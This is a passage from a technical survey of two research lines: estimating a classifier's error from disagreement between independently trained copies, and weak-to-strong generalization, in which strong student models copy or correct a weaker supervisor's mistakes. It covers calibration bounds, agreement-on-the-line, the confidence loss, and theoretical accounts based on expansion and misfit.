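| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In the calibrated case, the expected error is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.46$, the same as the disagreement. In the miscalibrated case, most copies still answer A, but B is now correct more often, so the expected error rises to $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.61$. Disagreement stays at 0.46 because the copies' answers have not changed.

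When all the copies give the same answer, its vote share is 1, and calibration requires such answers to always be correct. The copies in a calibrated set can therefore never all make the same mistake.

### How far the equality can be off

Since real vote shares are never perfectly calibrated, Jiang and colleagues also bound the gap between disagreement and error. They define the class-aggregated calibration error, or CACE, by adding up the differences between the two sides of the calibration condition:

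$$\text{CACE} = \sum_q \big| c(q) - q\, m(q) \big|.$$

The bound follows from the two sums in the proof. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{expected disagreement} - \text{expected error} = \sum_q q \,\big( c(q) - q\, m(q) \big).$$

The size of this sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes of its terms. Each term contains a factor $q$, which is at most 1, and dropping the factor can only make the total larger. Therefore

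$$\big|\text{expected disagreement} - \text{expected error}\big| \leq \text{CACE}.$$

In the miscalibrated example, A is correct on 40 percent of the questions instead of 70, B on 50 percent instead of 20, and C on 10 percent, as it should be. The CACE is $0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6$, while the actual gap is $0.61 - 0.46 = 0.15$. The bound is correct but loose because it drops the factor $q$ and does not allow positive and negative deviations to cancel.

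The bound was loose in the experiments too. To estimate the CACE, Jiang and colleagues divided the vote shares of 100 copies into ten intervals and compared the average vote share in each interval with the fraction of answers that were correct. On CIFAR-10, the CACE was 0.04 to 0.05 for copies trained on separate data and about 0.10 for copies trained on the same data, while the gaps between disagreement and test error were about 0.01 and 0.03. On CIFAR-100, the CACE was about 0.13 for separate data and 0.38 to 0.39 for the same data, while the gaps were about 0.015 and 0.09. Within each dataset, the CACE was larger where the gap was larger, but it was three to nine times the size of the gap.

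For networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, the CACE was 1.07. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here. Kirsch and Gal show that the CACE never exceeds 2, because $c(q)$ and $q\,m(q)$ each add up to 1 over all values of $q$. Jiang and colleagues give its range as 0 to the number of classes.

A large calibration error does not always mean a large gap, because calibration is sufficient for the equality but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues construct an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. On half of the questions 10 percent of the seeds answer 0, and on the other half 20 percent do. The disagreement is 18 percent on the first half and 32 percent on the second, or 25 percent overall. Calibration would require 0 to be correct on 10 percent of the first half and 20 percent of the second. If 0 is instead correct on 25 percent of the first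 half and never on the second, the error is $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$ on the first half and 0.20 on the second. This also averages to 25 percent, because the two deviations from calibration happen to cancel.

Disagreement can also help rank models even when it is a poor estimate of their error. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods of predicting accuracy on images that differ from the training images. On two such datasets, ImageNet-R and RxRx1, the vote shares were much less calibrated than on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Ranking models by agreement still came close to ranking them by accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. But a ranking does not show whether the best model is wrong on 5 percent of the questions or on 50.

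The theorem also doesn't explain why networks should be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues considered one reason why changing the order of the examples works almost as well as changing the data. Two copies that see the examples in different orders will see mostly different examples in the first few steps of training. If those steps largely determine the outcome, the copies would behave as if they had trained on separate data. But this can't explain why different starting weights have the same effect when the order is fixed. Jiang and colleagues suggested that different starting weights may lead networks to rely on different features of the images, and left the question to future work.

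One therefore has to assume calibration on new questions or check it with correct labels, an objection that critics took up in 2022.

### Averages over questions and over seeds

The equality concerns averages, and it can fail on every individual question. In the calibrated example, the expected disagreement of 0.46 matches the average error but not the expected error on any single question. Disagreement on one question therefore doesn't give the probability that a copy is wrong on that question.

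The theorem also averages over all possible seeds, so it does not guarantee that a particular pair's disagreement will equal that pair's error. One also cannot apply it to two copies as if they were the whole set of seeds. Every vote share would then be 0, ½ or 1, so calibration would require every answer on which the copies agree to be correct. For copies with different starting weights on CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues computed a CACE of 0.10 from 100 copies, 0.28 from five and 0.45 from two.

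A single pair nevertheless gave a fairly good estimate. Jiang and colleagues compared one pair of ResNet-18 networks with an average over four pairs, using networks that differed in their starting weights and were trained without data augmentation. The relative gap between error and disagreement averaged 11.2 percent with one pair and 3.4 percent with four. The extra pairs hardly improved the correlation between disagreement and error across training settings, so they help mainly in estimating the error itself.

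Jiang and Baek say it is an open problem why the disagreement of a single pair of models matches test error. The match suggests that disagreement varies little from pair to pair, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiments. For copies with different starting weights, disagreement averaged 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

Later experiments by Jordan help explain this. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The accuracy of the fully trained networks on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, but almost all of this variation came from chance differences specific to those test images. Networks that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the networks' true error rates, on an unlimited supply of similar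 images, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

He also found that errors on different images were almost independent. Given how often networks misclassified each image on average, knowing whether a network got one image wrong barely helped predict whether it would get another wrong. If so, a pair's disagreements on different images are nearly independent too. Comparing one pair on 10,000 images is then almost as good as drawing a new pair of seeds for each image, so one pair's disagreement rate can be close to the average over all seeds.

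Jordan used these results to test calibration indirectly. When there are two possible answers, the variance of the error on a question is half the expected disagreement. If the vote shares are calibrated, this averages to half of the expected error $e$. With independent errors, the variance of the measured error on a test set of $n$ questions should then be about

$$\frac{e}{2n}.$$

For an error of 10 percent and 10,000 questions, this formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. Jordan divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in 511 ways and trained networks to tell the groups apart. The formula predicted the standard deviation of their test error with $R^2 = 0.996$.

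The choice of seed affected the error rate more for BERT-large, a language model from 2018. Jordan fine-tuned it and a smaller version, BERT-base, 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing. He estimates that the true error rate had a standard deviation across runs of 2.08 percentage points for BERT-large and 0.21 points for BERT-base. Two copies of a model as unstable as BERT-large may have quite different error rates, so it would take several pairs to estimate the average disagreement reliably.

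## 2022 to 2023: the calibration condition is questioned

If vote shares are calibrated on the test questions, the expected disagreement between two copies equals their expected error. Kirsch and Gal objected in 2022 that checking this condition requires the correct answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration got worse on images from a different source than the training images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate accuracy from agreement without relying on calibration, but it needs correct labels for another set of questions, closer to the training data.

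### Checking calibration requires the correct answers

In their short proof, Kirsch and Gal restate class-aggregated calibration as the condition that two vote shares have identical distributions. The first is the vote share of the correct answer to a randomly chosen question. The second is the vote share of the answer that a randomly chosen copy gives to a randomly chosen question. In the calibrated three-answer example, each vote share is 0.7 in 70 percent of cases, 0.2 in 20 percent and 0.1 in 10 percent.

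For disagreement to equal error, the two procedures only need to produce the same average vote share. The calibration condition is therefore much stronger than the conclusion drawn from it, and Kirsch and Gal remark that the conclusion follows almost immediately.

The first procedure uses the correct answers, so one can't check the condition from the copies' answers alone. One could label 1,000 of the test questions and compare the labels with the vote shares. But Kirsch and Gal call the approach circular, because anyone who has those labels might as well use them to measure the error directly.

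Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the note. But they wrote that one can apparently assume calibration when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

That is a fair reading of their own CIFAR-10 results, but it is too optimistic for fine-tuned language models. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, and the gap between the copies' error and disagreement implies a calibration error (CACE) of at least 0.097.

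Labels would be more useful if one could check calibration once, on questions with known answers, and then rely on it for other questions. This would avoid the circularity, but only if calibration carries over to those other questions.

### Calibration on harder and less familiar images

Kirsch and Gal trained 25 copies of a WideResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They tested the copies on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes to the CIFAR-10 images. For each test set, they measured the calibration error on the images where the copies disagreed least, then measured it again each time they added images with more disagreement.

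The calibration error rose on both test sets as they added these images, and it was higher overall on CINIC-10. This was true for class-aggregated calibration, class-wise calibration and the usual measure, which uses only the most probable answer.

The rise within CIFAR-10 is not very surprising. When nearly all copies agree on an easy image, they are almost always right, so there is little room for miscalibration. Adding the contested images raises the calibration error to its value on the full test set, which can still be low. The difference between the two test sets matters more, because a check on CIFAR-10 would have made calibration on CINIC-10 look better than it was.

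Kirsch and Gal repeated the experiment with large pretrained networks. They trained only the final layer, using the photographs in PACS, and tested on its art, cartoons and sketches together. Calibration again deteriorated as disagreement grew. The ensemble in the main version mixed five network designs, so its members differed in more than their seeds. But the same pattern appeared with five copies built on a single frozen network, which is closer to strong students that share a pretrained model.

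As Kirsch and Gal added contested images, the calibration error kept rising, but the gap between error and disagreement leveled off, and error grew almost linearly with disagreement. They rule out a shortage of contested images as the explanation, because on CINIC-10 the first group contained 50,000 images and each later step added about 10,000. They conclude that the calibration measures don't explain why disagreement tracks error so well. Poor calibration therefore removes the guarantee that disagreement is close to error, but it doesn't show that the two are far apart.

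They also found that the copies' averaged probabilities were better calibrated than their vote shares, so the earlier studies of such averages may make vote shares look better calibrated than they are.

### Agreement-on-the-line

If calibration doesn't carry over to new data, some other relation between agreement and accuracy might. In 2021, John Miller and others found that plotting many models' accuracy on a familiar test set against their accuracy on a shifted one often gives points close to a straight line. Fitting that line requires correct labels for both test sets. Baek and colleagues built on this finding by plotting agreement instead, with one point for each pair of models, which requires no labels.

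"Agreement-on-the-Line" (2022) examined hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks, including pairs with different designs. When the networks' accuracy on shifted data was linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, agreement between networks was too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement showed no linear relationship when accuracy showed none. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement sometimes fell on a line too, but generally not on the same line as accuracy.

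The lines are straight only after the rates are put through the probit transform. It replaces each rate with the value that has that share of the standard normal distribution below it, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent becomes about 2. The simplest version of the method fits a line to the agreement rates and uses it to convert a model's accuracy on the familiar data into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

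CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set made to resemble CIFAR-10, shows how this works. The agreement line there has a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. A network that is right on 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images has a transformed accuracy of 1.645, so the estimate is

$$0.839 \times 1.645 - 0.226 = 1.154,$$

which corresponds to an accuracy of 87.6 percent. The true accuracy line has a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, which gives 83.5 percent. The estimate is 4 points too high. This was the only one of six datasets with straight lines on which the two slopes differed significantly. On CIFAR-10.1, a similar test set, the same calculation gives 88.6 percent from the agreement line and 87.9 from the accuracy line.

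The better version of the method also uses the agreement of the particular models one wants to evaluate. Leaving out the probit transform, if accuracy and agreement follow the same line with slope $a$, then for any pair of models

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{agreement}_{\text{new}} = a \, (\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{agreement}_{\text{familiar}}),$$

where accuracy is the average of the two models. The intercept cancels in the subtraction. Suppose two copies are right on 85 percent of the familiar questions and agree on 95 percent, and that the slope is 1. If they agree on 90 percent of the new questions, their estimated accuracy there is 80 percent. Reading disagreement directly as error would have given an error of 10 percent instead of 20.

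Baek and colleagues measure the gap between agreement and accuracy on familiar data and use it to correct their estimates on new data. When disagreement equals error on the familiar data, no correction is needed. Most of the model pairs they checked on CIFAR-10 did not satisfy this equality, but the corrected estimates were still accurate. In the full procedure, called ALine-D, applying the correction to each pair on the probit scale gives one equation per pair, and the estimated accuracies are those that best satisfy all the equations. ALine-D needs at least three models.

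The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracies in percentage points. The threshold method, by Garg and colleagues, picks a confidence cutoff so that the share of familiar questions below it equals the model's known error on them. The share of new questions below the same cutoff is then the estimate of the model's error on those. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow a line, with 1 being a perfect fit.

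| New data | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | Agreement read as accuracy | Confidence threshold | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 5.98 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 5.42 | 4.35 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 6.70 | 1.14 | 2.06 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 8.99 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 6.79 | 11.93 | 5.47 |
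| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 7.35 | 12.12 | 4.95 |

On every dataset, ALine-D estimated accuracy better than using agreement itself as the estimate. This comparison is somewhat unfair to seed disagreement, because many of the pairs combined models with different designs, and the equality between agreement and accuracy was never meant to apply to such pairs.

The method also worked on a language task. Baek and colleagues used it to estimate how 99 models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages would score on questions about Amazon product reviews, with an average error of 2.8 points. The method does not require a large collection of models. Copies of one network, saved at intervals during a single training run, gave enough pairs to estimate its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within about 2 points on average, and on ImageNetV2 to within about 4.

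On the tissue and wildlife images, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, the estimates were off by about 5 points. Baek and colleagues point out that a user would have had a warning, because it takes no labels to see that the agreement rates don't fall on a line.

A straight agreement line doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement rates fit a line almost perfectly, yet the estimates were off by nearly 4 points. In principle, the error could be larger if every model made the same mistakes on the new questions. Accuracy would then fall while agreement stayed the same, and the agreement line would look as straight as before. The match between the accuracy and agreement lines is an observed pattern, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that it always holds.

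The method also requires correct labels for the familiar data. A supervisor of a stronger model might have these for questions that people can answer, and could then treat harder questions as the new data. Baek and colleagues mostly tested changes in the source or quality of images, and did not test a shift from easier to harder questions.

### How much training runs vary

Even if the average disagreement over all seeds equals the average error, a user will have only a few copies. Jordan found, using 60,000 networks, that fully trained copies have nearly the same true error rate. To study what makes their answers differ, he varied the starting weights, the order of the examples and the random alterations of the images, separately and together. With long training, changing the starting weights alone produced as much variation in test accuracy as changing all three.

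Jordan trained pairs of networks with identical seeds but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of the test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds. This replicates an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen and helps explain why Jiang and colleagues saw similar disagreement whichever source of randomness they varied. Training amplifies any small difference until the networks disagree about as much as they ever will.

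Not every training procedure behaves this way. A regularized linear classifier has a single best solution, so repeated training leads to practically the same model. When Jordan retrained one on CIFAR-10, its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 percentage points. Copies of such a model hardly ever disagree, even though they misclassify many images. Jordan also proves that calibrated copies must vary. With $k$ possible answers, $n$ test questions and an average error of $e$, the expected variance of their measured error is at least

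$$\frac{e}{nk}.$$

Two training setups can also have the same error but different amounts of variation. Jordan lowered the average accuracy of his CIFAR-10 networks to about 87.5 percent in two ways, by removing data augmentation and by removing 80 percent of the training images. The variance of the accuracy was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with fewer images. Combining the networks raised the accuracy to 91.2 percent without augmentation and to 89.8 percent with fewer images. Jordan did not measure disagreement here, but both results suggest that the networks disagreed more without augmentation. If they did, disagreement can't have equaled error in both setups.

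A single pair of networks is less representative when training is short. After four passes through the data, the networks' true error rates had an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.033 after 64 passes. This matters for strong students because researchers may stop their training early.

Unfamiliar data have a similar but smaller effect. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true error rates varied on several kinds of images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. Among 50 such networks, the best and worst would typically differ by more than 1 point on sketches.

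That is still much smaller than the gap on PACS, where error could exceed disagreement by more than 40 points. Training more copies would make the estimate of average disagreement more precise, but it would not close such a gap.

### The part of the error that copies share

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, a 2023 paper on bias and variance in neural networks, derives the equality in a way that makes the missing information explicit. It represents each answer as a list with a 1 in that answer's position and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance between a copy's answer and the correct one is then 0 if the copy is right and 2 if it is wrong, because a wrong answer differs from the correct one in two positions. The average squared error is therefore twice the error rate $e$.

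The decomposition that Krogh and Vedelsby used for ensembles splits this squared error into two parts. One is the spread of the copies around their average. The average of the copies' lists is just the list of vote shares, and the spread works out to $1 - \sum_k v_k(x)^2$, which is the expected disagreement. The other part is the squared distance between the vote shares and the correct answer. Writing $b$ for its average over questions and $d$ for the expected disagreement gives

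$$2e = b + d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e = \frac{b + d}{2}.$$

This holds whether or not the vote shares are calibrated. Disagreement equals error exactly when $b = d$, and calibration is one way to ensure that. If every copy gives the same wrong answer to a question, that question contributes 2 to the average $b$ and nothing to $d$.

On BoolQ, twice the error is 29.9 percent and the disagreement is 5.22 percent, so $b$ is about 24.7 percent, almost five times $d$. Suppose a user measures a disagreement of 8 percent on another task. The error is 8 percent if $b = d$, but about 23 percent if the ratio of $b$ to $d$ is the same as on BoolQ.

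The user therefore needs some evidence about the size of $b$ on the questions at hand before using disagreement to estimate error. A small sample of correct labels would distinguish these two cases, since one would expect about 8 mistakes in 100 answers in one and 23 in the other. Without such labels, the user has to assume that a relation measured elsewhere still holds, either the equality itself or the line that Baek and colleagues fit. For students of the same weak supervisor, $b$ also includes every supervisor mistake that all of them copy.

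## 2023 to 2025: strong students copy some of their supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that, in many cases, strong students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes, though they corrected many others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*) looked at the supervisor mistakes that a student trained on correct labels would have avoided. Students trained on the supervisor's labels corrected about 72 percent of these and copied the rest.

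### The experiments and the gap recovered

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that ranged from very small to very large. They tested them in three settings:

- 22 language datasets on subjects such as sentiment, ethics and commonsense reasoning, which they turned into questions with two possible answers.
- Chess puzzles, in which the model has to find the best move.
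- Pairs of ChatGPT responses, in which the model has to predict which one a person preferred.

The ceiling model trained on the same questions as the student, but with correct answers. On the language tasks, the supervisor's labels were probabilities, so a student might learn from "70 percent yes" instead of "yes".

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

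Goel and colleagues repeated the language experiments with newer models, pairing four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 15 of the datasets. On average, the supervisors answered 79.2 percent of the questions correctly, the students 82.5 percent and the ceiling models 86.3 percent. The students recovered $3.3 / 7.1$, or about 46 percent, of the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling models. PGR is zero when a student is only as accurate as its supervisor and negative when it is less accurate.

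Students clearly outperformed their supervisors on the language tasks and usually in chess, but improved much less when predicting people's preferences. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, trained a student of 8 billion parameters with a supervisor of half a billion and found improvements on all 21 language datasets where there was any gap to recover.

### How to measure copying

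PGR compares accuracies, so it doesn't show which of the supervisor's mistakes a student has copied. The copying rate is the share of the supervisor's errors on held-out examples where the student gives the same wrong answer, and the correction rate is the share where it gives the right one. With two possible answers, the two rates add up to 100 percent.

For such questions, one can work out the copying rate from the supervisor's accuracy $W$, the student's accuracy $S$ and the rate $A$ at which they agree. Every question falls into one of four groups: both are right, both are wrong, the student corrects a mistake, or the student gets wrong what the supervisor got right. Adding up the groups that make up $W$, $S$ and $A$ gives

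$$\text{both wrong} = \frac{1 + A - W - S}{2}, \qquad \text{copying rate} = \frac{1 + A - W - S}{2(1 - W)}.$$

In the earlier example, the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time and the student 75 percent, with a ceiling of 90 percent. If they agree on 75 percent of the questions, both are wrong on 20 percent, so the student has copied half of the supervisor's mistakes. The copying rate is 37.5 percent if they agree on 65 percent of the questions, and 62.5 percent if they agree on 85 percent. The PGR is one half in all three cases.

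Agreement minus the supervisor's accuracy, $A - W$, equals the share of questions on which both models are wrong minus the share on which only the student is wrong. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must have copied more mistakes than it introduced. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high for students that simply trained on the weak labels, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

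Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, was right. When only the ceiling model was right, students answered correctly 71.9 percent of the time and copied the supervisor's mistake the other 28.1 percent. When only the supervisor was right, students answered correctly 42.2 percent of the time, so they had evidently learned something from their supervisors that the ceiling models had not learned from correct labels.

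The 71.9 percent excludes mistakes that the supervisor and the ceiling model both made, and students probably corrected a smaller share of those. On average, supervisors were wrong on 20.8 percent of the questions, and students were only 3.3 points more accurate. If students had kept all of the supervisor's right answers, they would have corrected just 16 percent of its mistakes. To correct half of them, they would have had to lose about 9 percent of the supervisor's right answers. Goel and colleagues also trained their students with the confidence loss described below, which tends to reduce copying.

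Gains were larger when the supervisor and the student had made less similar mistakes before the student's training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85 across all tasks and model pairs, and −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. A student can more easily correct its supervisor's mistake if it doesn't already tend to make the same one.

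### Larger students copy less, longer training copies more

Burns and colleagues found that on the language tasks, the larger the student was relative to its supervisor, the less often the two agreed, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. This happened even though a larger student has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives, and so might be expected to copy more.

Longer training had the opposite effect. Students could start to get worse before they had seen any question twice, so they must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual labels. This is why stopping early helped so much in these experiments.

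Large students also need enough pretraining to beat their supervisor. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using 154 snapshots of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, from different points in its pretraining. They trained a student from each snapshot on a 1-billion-parameter supervisor's labels for questions about which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. Students from about the first 15 snapshots failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones did, but their accuracy then leveled off and fluctuated instead of approaching 100%. A second model, OLMo-7B, showed the same pattern over 317 snapshots.

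Yao and colleagues also simulated longer training in a simple mathematical model. A well-pretrained student quickly became better than its supervisor, then its error slowly rose back toward the supervisor's level over 2,000 steps.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives one explanation for the drift. In the networks it analyzes, a student learns the different components of the task at different speeds, and it learns the accidental part of the supervisor's error more slowly than the task. For a period during training, the student has therefore learned most of the task but little of that error. But if the task has a component that the supervisor could not represent at all, the improvement is limited no matter when training stops.

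### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors to test whether copying depends on the kind of mistake. The students were linear classifiers that used features from a pretrained model. One supervisor used a subset of the same features, so the student could reproduce its labels exactly, including the mistakes. Another gave correct labels except for random errors, which no student could predict, and a third combined the two kinds of error. Students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

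They also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. The students then recovered almost none of the gap. Their underlying knowledge was the same as before, but repeating the supplied answer was now the easiest way to fit the labels.

Real supervisors often err because they rely on a feature that usually goes with the right answer. A supervisor that has mostly seen waterbirds over water, for example, may recognize them by the background and misclassify waterbirds on land. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies students of such supervisors. If unusual cases make up the same share of the supervisor's training data and of the data it labels, the student improves on its supervisor given enough labels. The improvement shrinks with the square of the difference between the two shares, and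 it can disappear. Giving the student many more photographs of waterbirds on land may therefore reduce the improvement, presumably because the supervisor would label many of them wrongly.

How students train on the labels also affects how often they copy mistakes. *ErrOPD* (2026) measured copying in distillation, where a student learns to match the probabilities of a teacher, which need not be the weaker model. The teacher had learned to cut lists short after the seventh item, and did so in 2.25 percent of its outputs. The experiment compared students trained with two measures of how far their probabilities are from the teacher's. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student that almost never does something the teacher sometimes does, and students trained with it made the mistake in about 1.5 percent of their outputs, two thirds as often as the teacher. Reverse KL penalizes a student for doing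 things the teacher rarely does, and students trained with it never made the mistake in 6,400 outputs. This mistake was rare, though, and reverse KL does not similarly discourage a wrong answer that the teacher gives almost every time.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by rewarding students for being confident in their own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. Let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's current answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The loss is

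$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for the difference between a predicted probability and a label. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises early in training, so the student first learns from the supervisor and then relies more on itself.

This is the same as training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent, the student gives it 80 percent and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The student's answer rounds to 1, so its new target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$. The combined target favors "yes", whereas the supervisor's label alone would have pushed the student toward "no". The same calculation helps preserve wrong answers the student already favors, so the method only helps if the student's early answers are mostly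 better than the labels it disagrees with.

Students trained with the confidence loss did better on many of the language tasks. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It also made students agree with their supervisors much less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

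The benefit is less clear for smaller models. In EleutherAI's experiments, the confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect in models of roughly that size. EleutherAI also trained a new copy of the student on the first student's answers, but this did not consistently improve performance.

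### Why copying a mistake can be costly

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can become more accurate than its labels just by fitting them, even when the supervisor's mistakes are not random. The argument concerns students that treat similar questions alike.

Suppose the supervisor labels a fraction $\alpha$ of the truly positive film reviews "negative". The theory assumes that the student usually gives the same answer to a review and to its neighbors, which are reviews similar to it. It also assumes expansion, which means that mislabeled reviews have many correctly labeled neighbors. More precisely, for some constant $c$, the neighbors of any sufficiently large set containing a share $u$ of the mislabeled reviews must include at least a share $cu$ of the correctly labeled ones.

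A simplified version of the argument, for a student that always answers neighbors alike, goes as follows. Let $k$ be the student's copying rate.

1. The student corrects a fraction $1-k$ of the mistakes, and so differs from the supervisor on a share $(1-k)\alpha$ of the reviews.
2. It also gives the wrong answer to the neighbors of the mistakes it copies. By expansion, these include at least a share $ck(1-\alpha)$ of the reviews, all of which the supervisor labeled correctly. The student differs from the supervisor on these too.

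If $D$ is the share of these reviews on which the student and the supervisor differ, then

$$D \geq (1-k)\alpha + ck(1-\alpha).$$

Provided that $c(1-\alpha)$ is greater than $\alpha$, we can rearrange this to bound the copying rate:

$$k \leq \frac{D - \alpha}{c(1-\alpha) - \alpha}.$$

Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20 percent of the positive reviews and $c$ is 0.75. A student that differs from the supervisor on 24 percent of those reviews can have copied at most $0.04/0.4$, or 10 percent, of the mistakes. Under these assumptions, copying a mistake makes the student differ from more labels than correcting it does, so fitting the labels closely pushes the student toward the right answers. The published theory is more general because it only requires students to be consistent on average and also covers questions the supervisor left unlabeled.

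Whether expansion holds depends on which questions the student treats as similar. The supervisor from the first section marks every review containing the word "not" as negative. If the student treats "not a dull minute" as similar to "never a dull minute", the mislabeled review has a correctly labeled neighbor. If it instead groups reviews by whether they contain "not", the mislabeled reviews have only each other as neighbors. Then $c$ is close to zero, the bound no longer applies, and the student incurs almost no penalty for copying the rule. Checking whether expansion holds requires knowing which labels are wrong.

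*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposes a related explanation for how students learn things their supervisors don't know. Some examples contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can recognize, and a hard one, which only the student can. For instance, a review might call a film "wonderful" and also praise it through irony. The supervisor labels the review correctly because of the word "wonderful", and the student can learn from that label how to read the irony. It can then correctly label ironic reviews that contain no such word. Even a small share of examples with both patterns can help the student a lot.

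### The misfit between student and supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, take a geometric approach to students that predict numbers. They define the misfit as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Their main result is

$$\text{error}(\text{student}) \leq \text{error}(\text{supervisor}) - \text{misfit},$$

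where both errors are average squared distances from the true values. In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the labels.

The result assumes that the student finds the best fit to the labels among the functions it can learn, and that these functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. It also assumes that the student can represent the true function exactly (realizability).

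We can see why the result holds by treating each function as a point, with functions that make similar predictions close together. The student is the point in its set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is another point in that set. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, the student could move slightly toward the truth and get closer to the supervisor, so it would not be the closest point. Because of this angle, the three points form a triangle in which the squares of the two sides that meet at the student add up to at most the square of the third side. The first two squares are the misfit and the student's error, and the third is the supervisor's error.

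For example, suppose the supervisor's error has one component of size 2 that the student can't represent and one of size 1 that it can. The supervisor's squared error is $4 + 1 = 5$, the misfit is 4 and the student's squared error is 1. If the sizes are swapped, the supervisor is just as accurate but the student's squared error is 4. Li and Cai give a similar example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, while the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can do worse than its supervisors in their example because it can't represent the truth exactly.

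Misfit is easy to measure without correct answers, so the inequality could in principle guarantee a minimum improvement without them. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the inequality to classification, with a different measure of misfit, and tested it on real data. With GPT-2 as supervisor and three larger versions of GPT-2 as students, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss on each of four language datasets. But the misfit was consistently larger than the improvement, so treating it as a guaranteed minimum would have overstated how much the students improved.

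Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to a failure of realizability, the assumption that the student can represent the true answers exactly. Their students could not, since they still had considerable loss after training on correct labels. When they measured improvement relative to the best student they could train, instead of the truth, it matched the misfit much more closely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticizes the same assumption because it does not explain why the student usually has to be larger than the supervisor.

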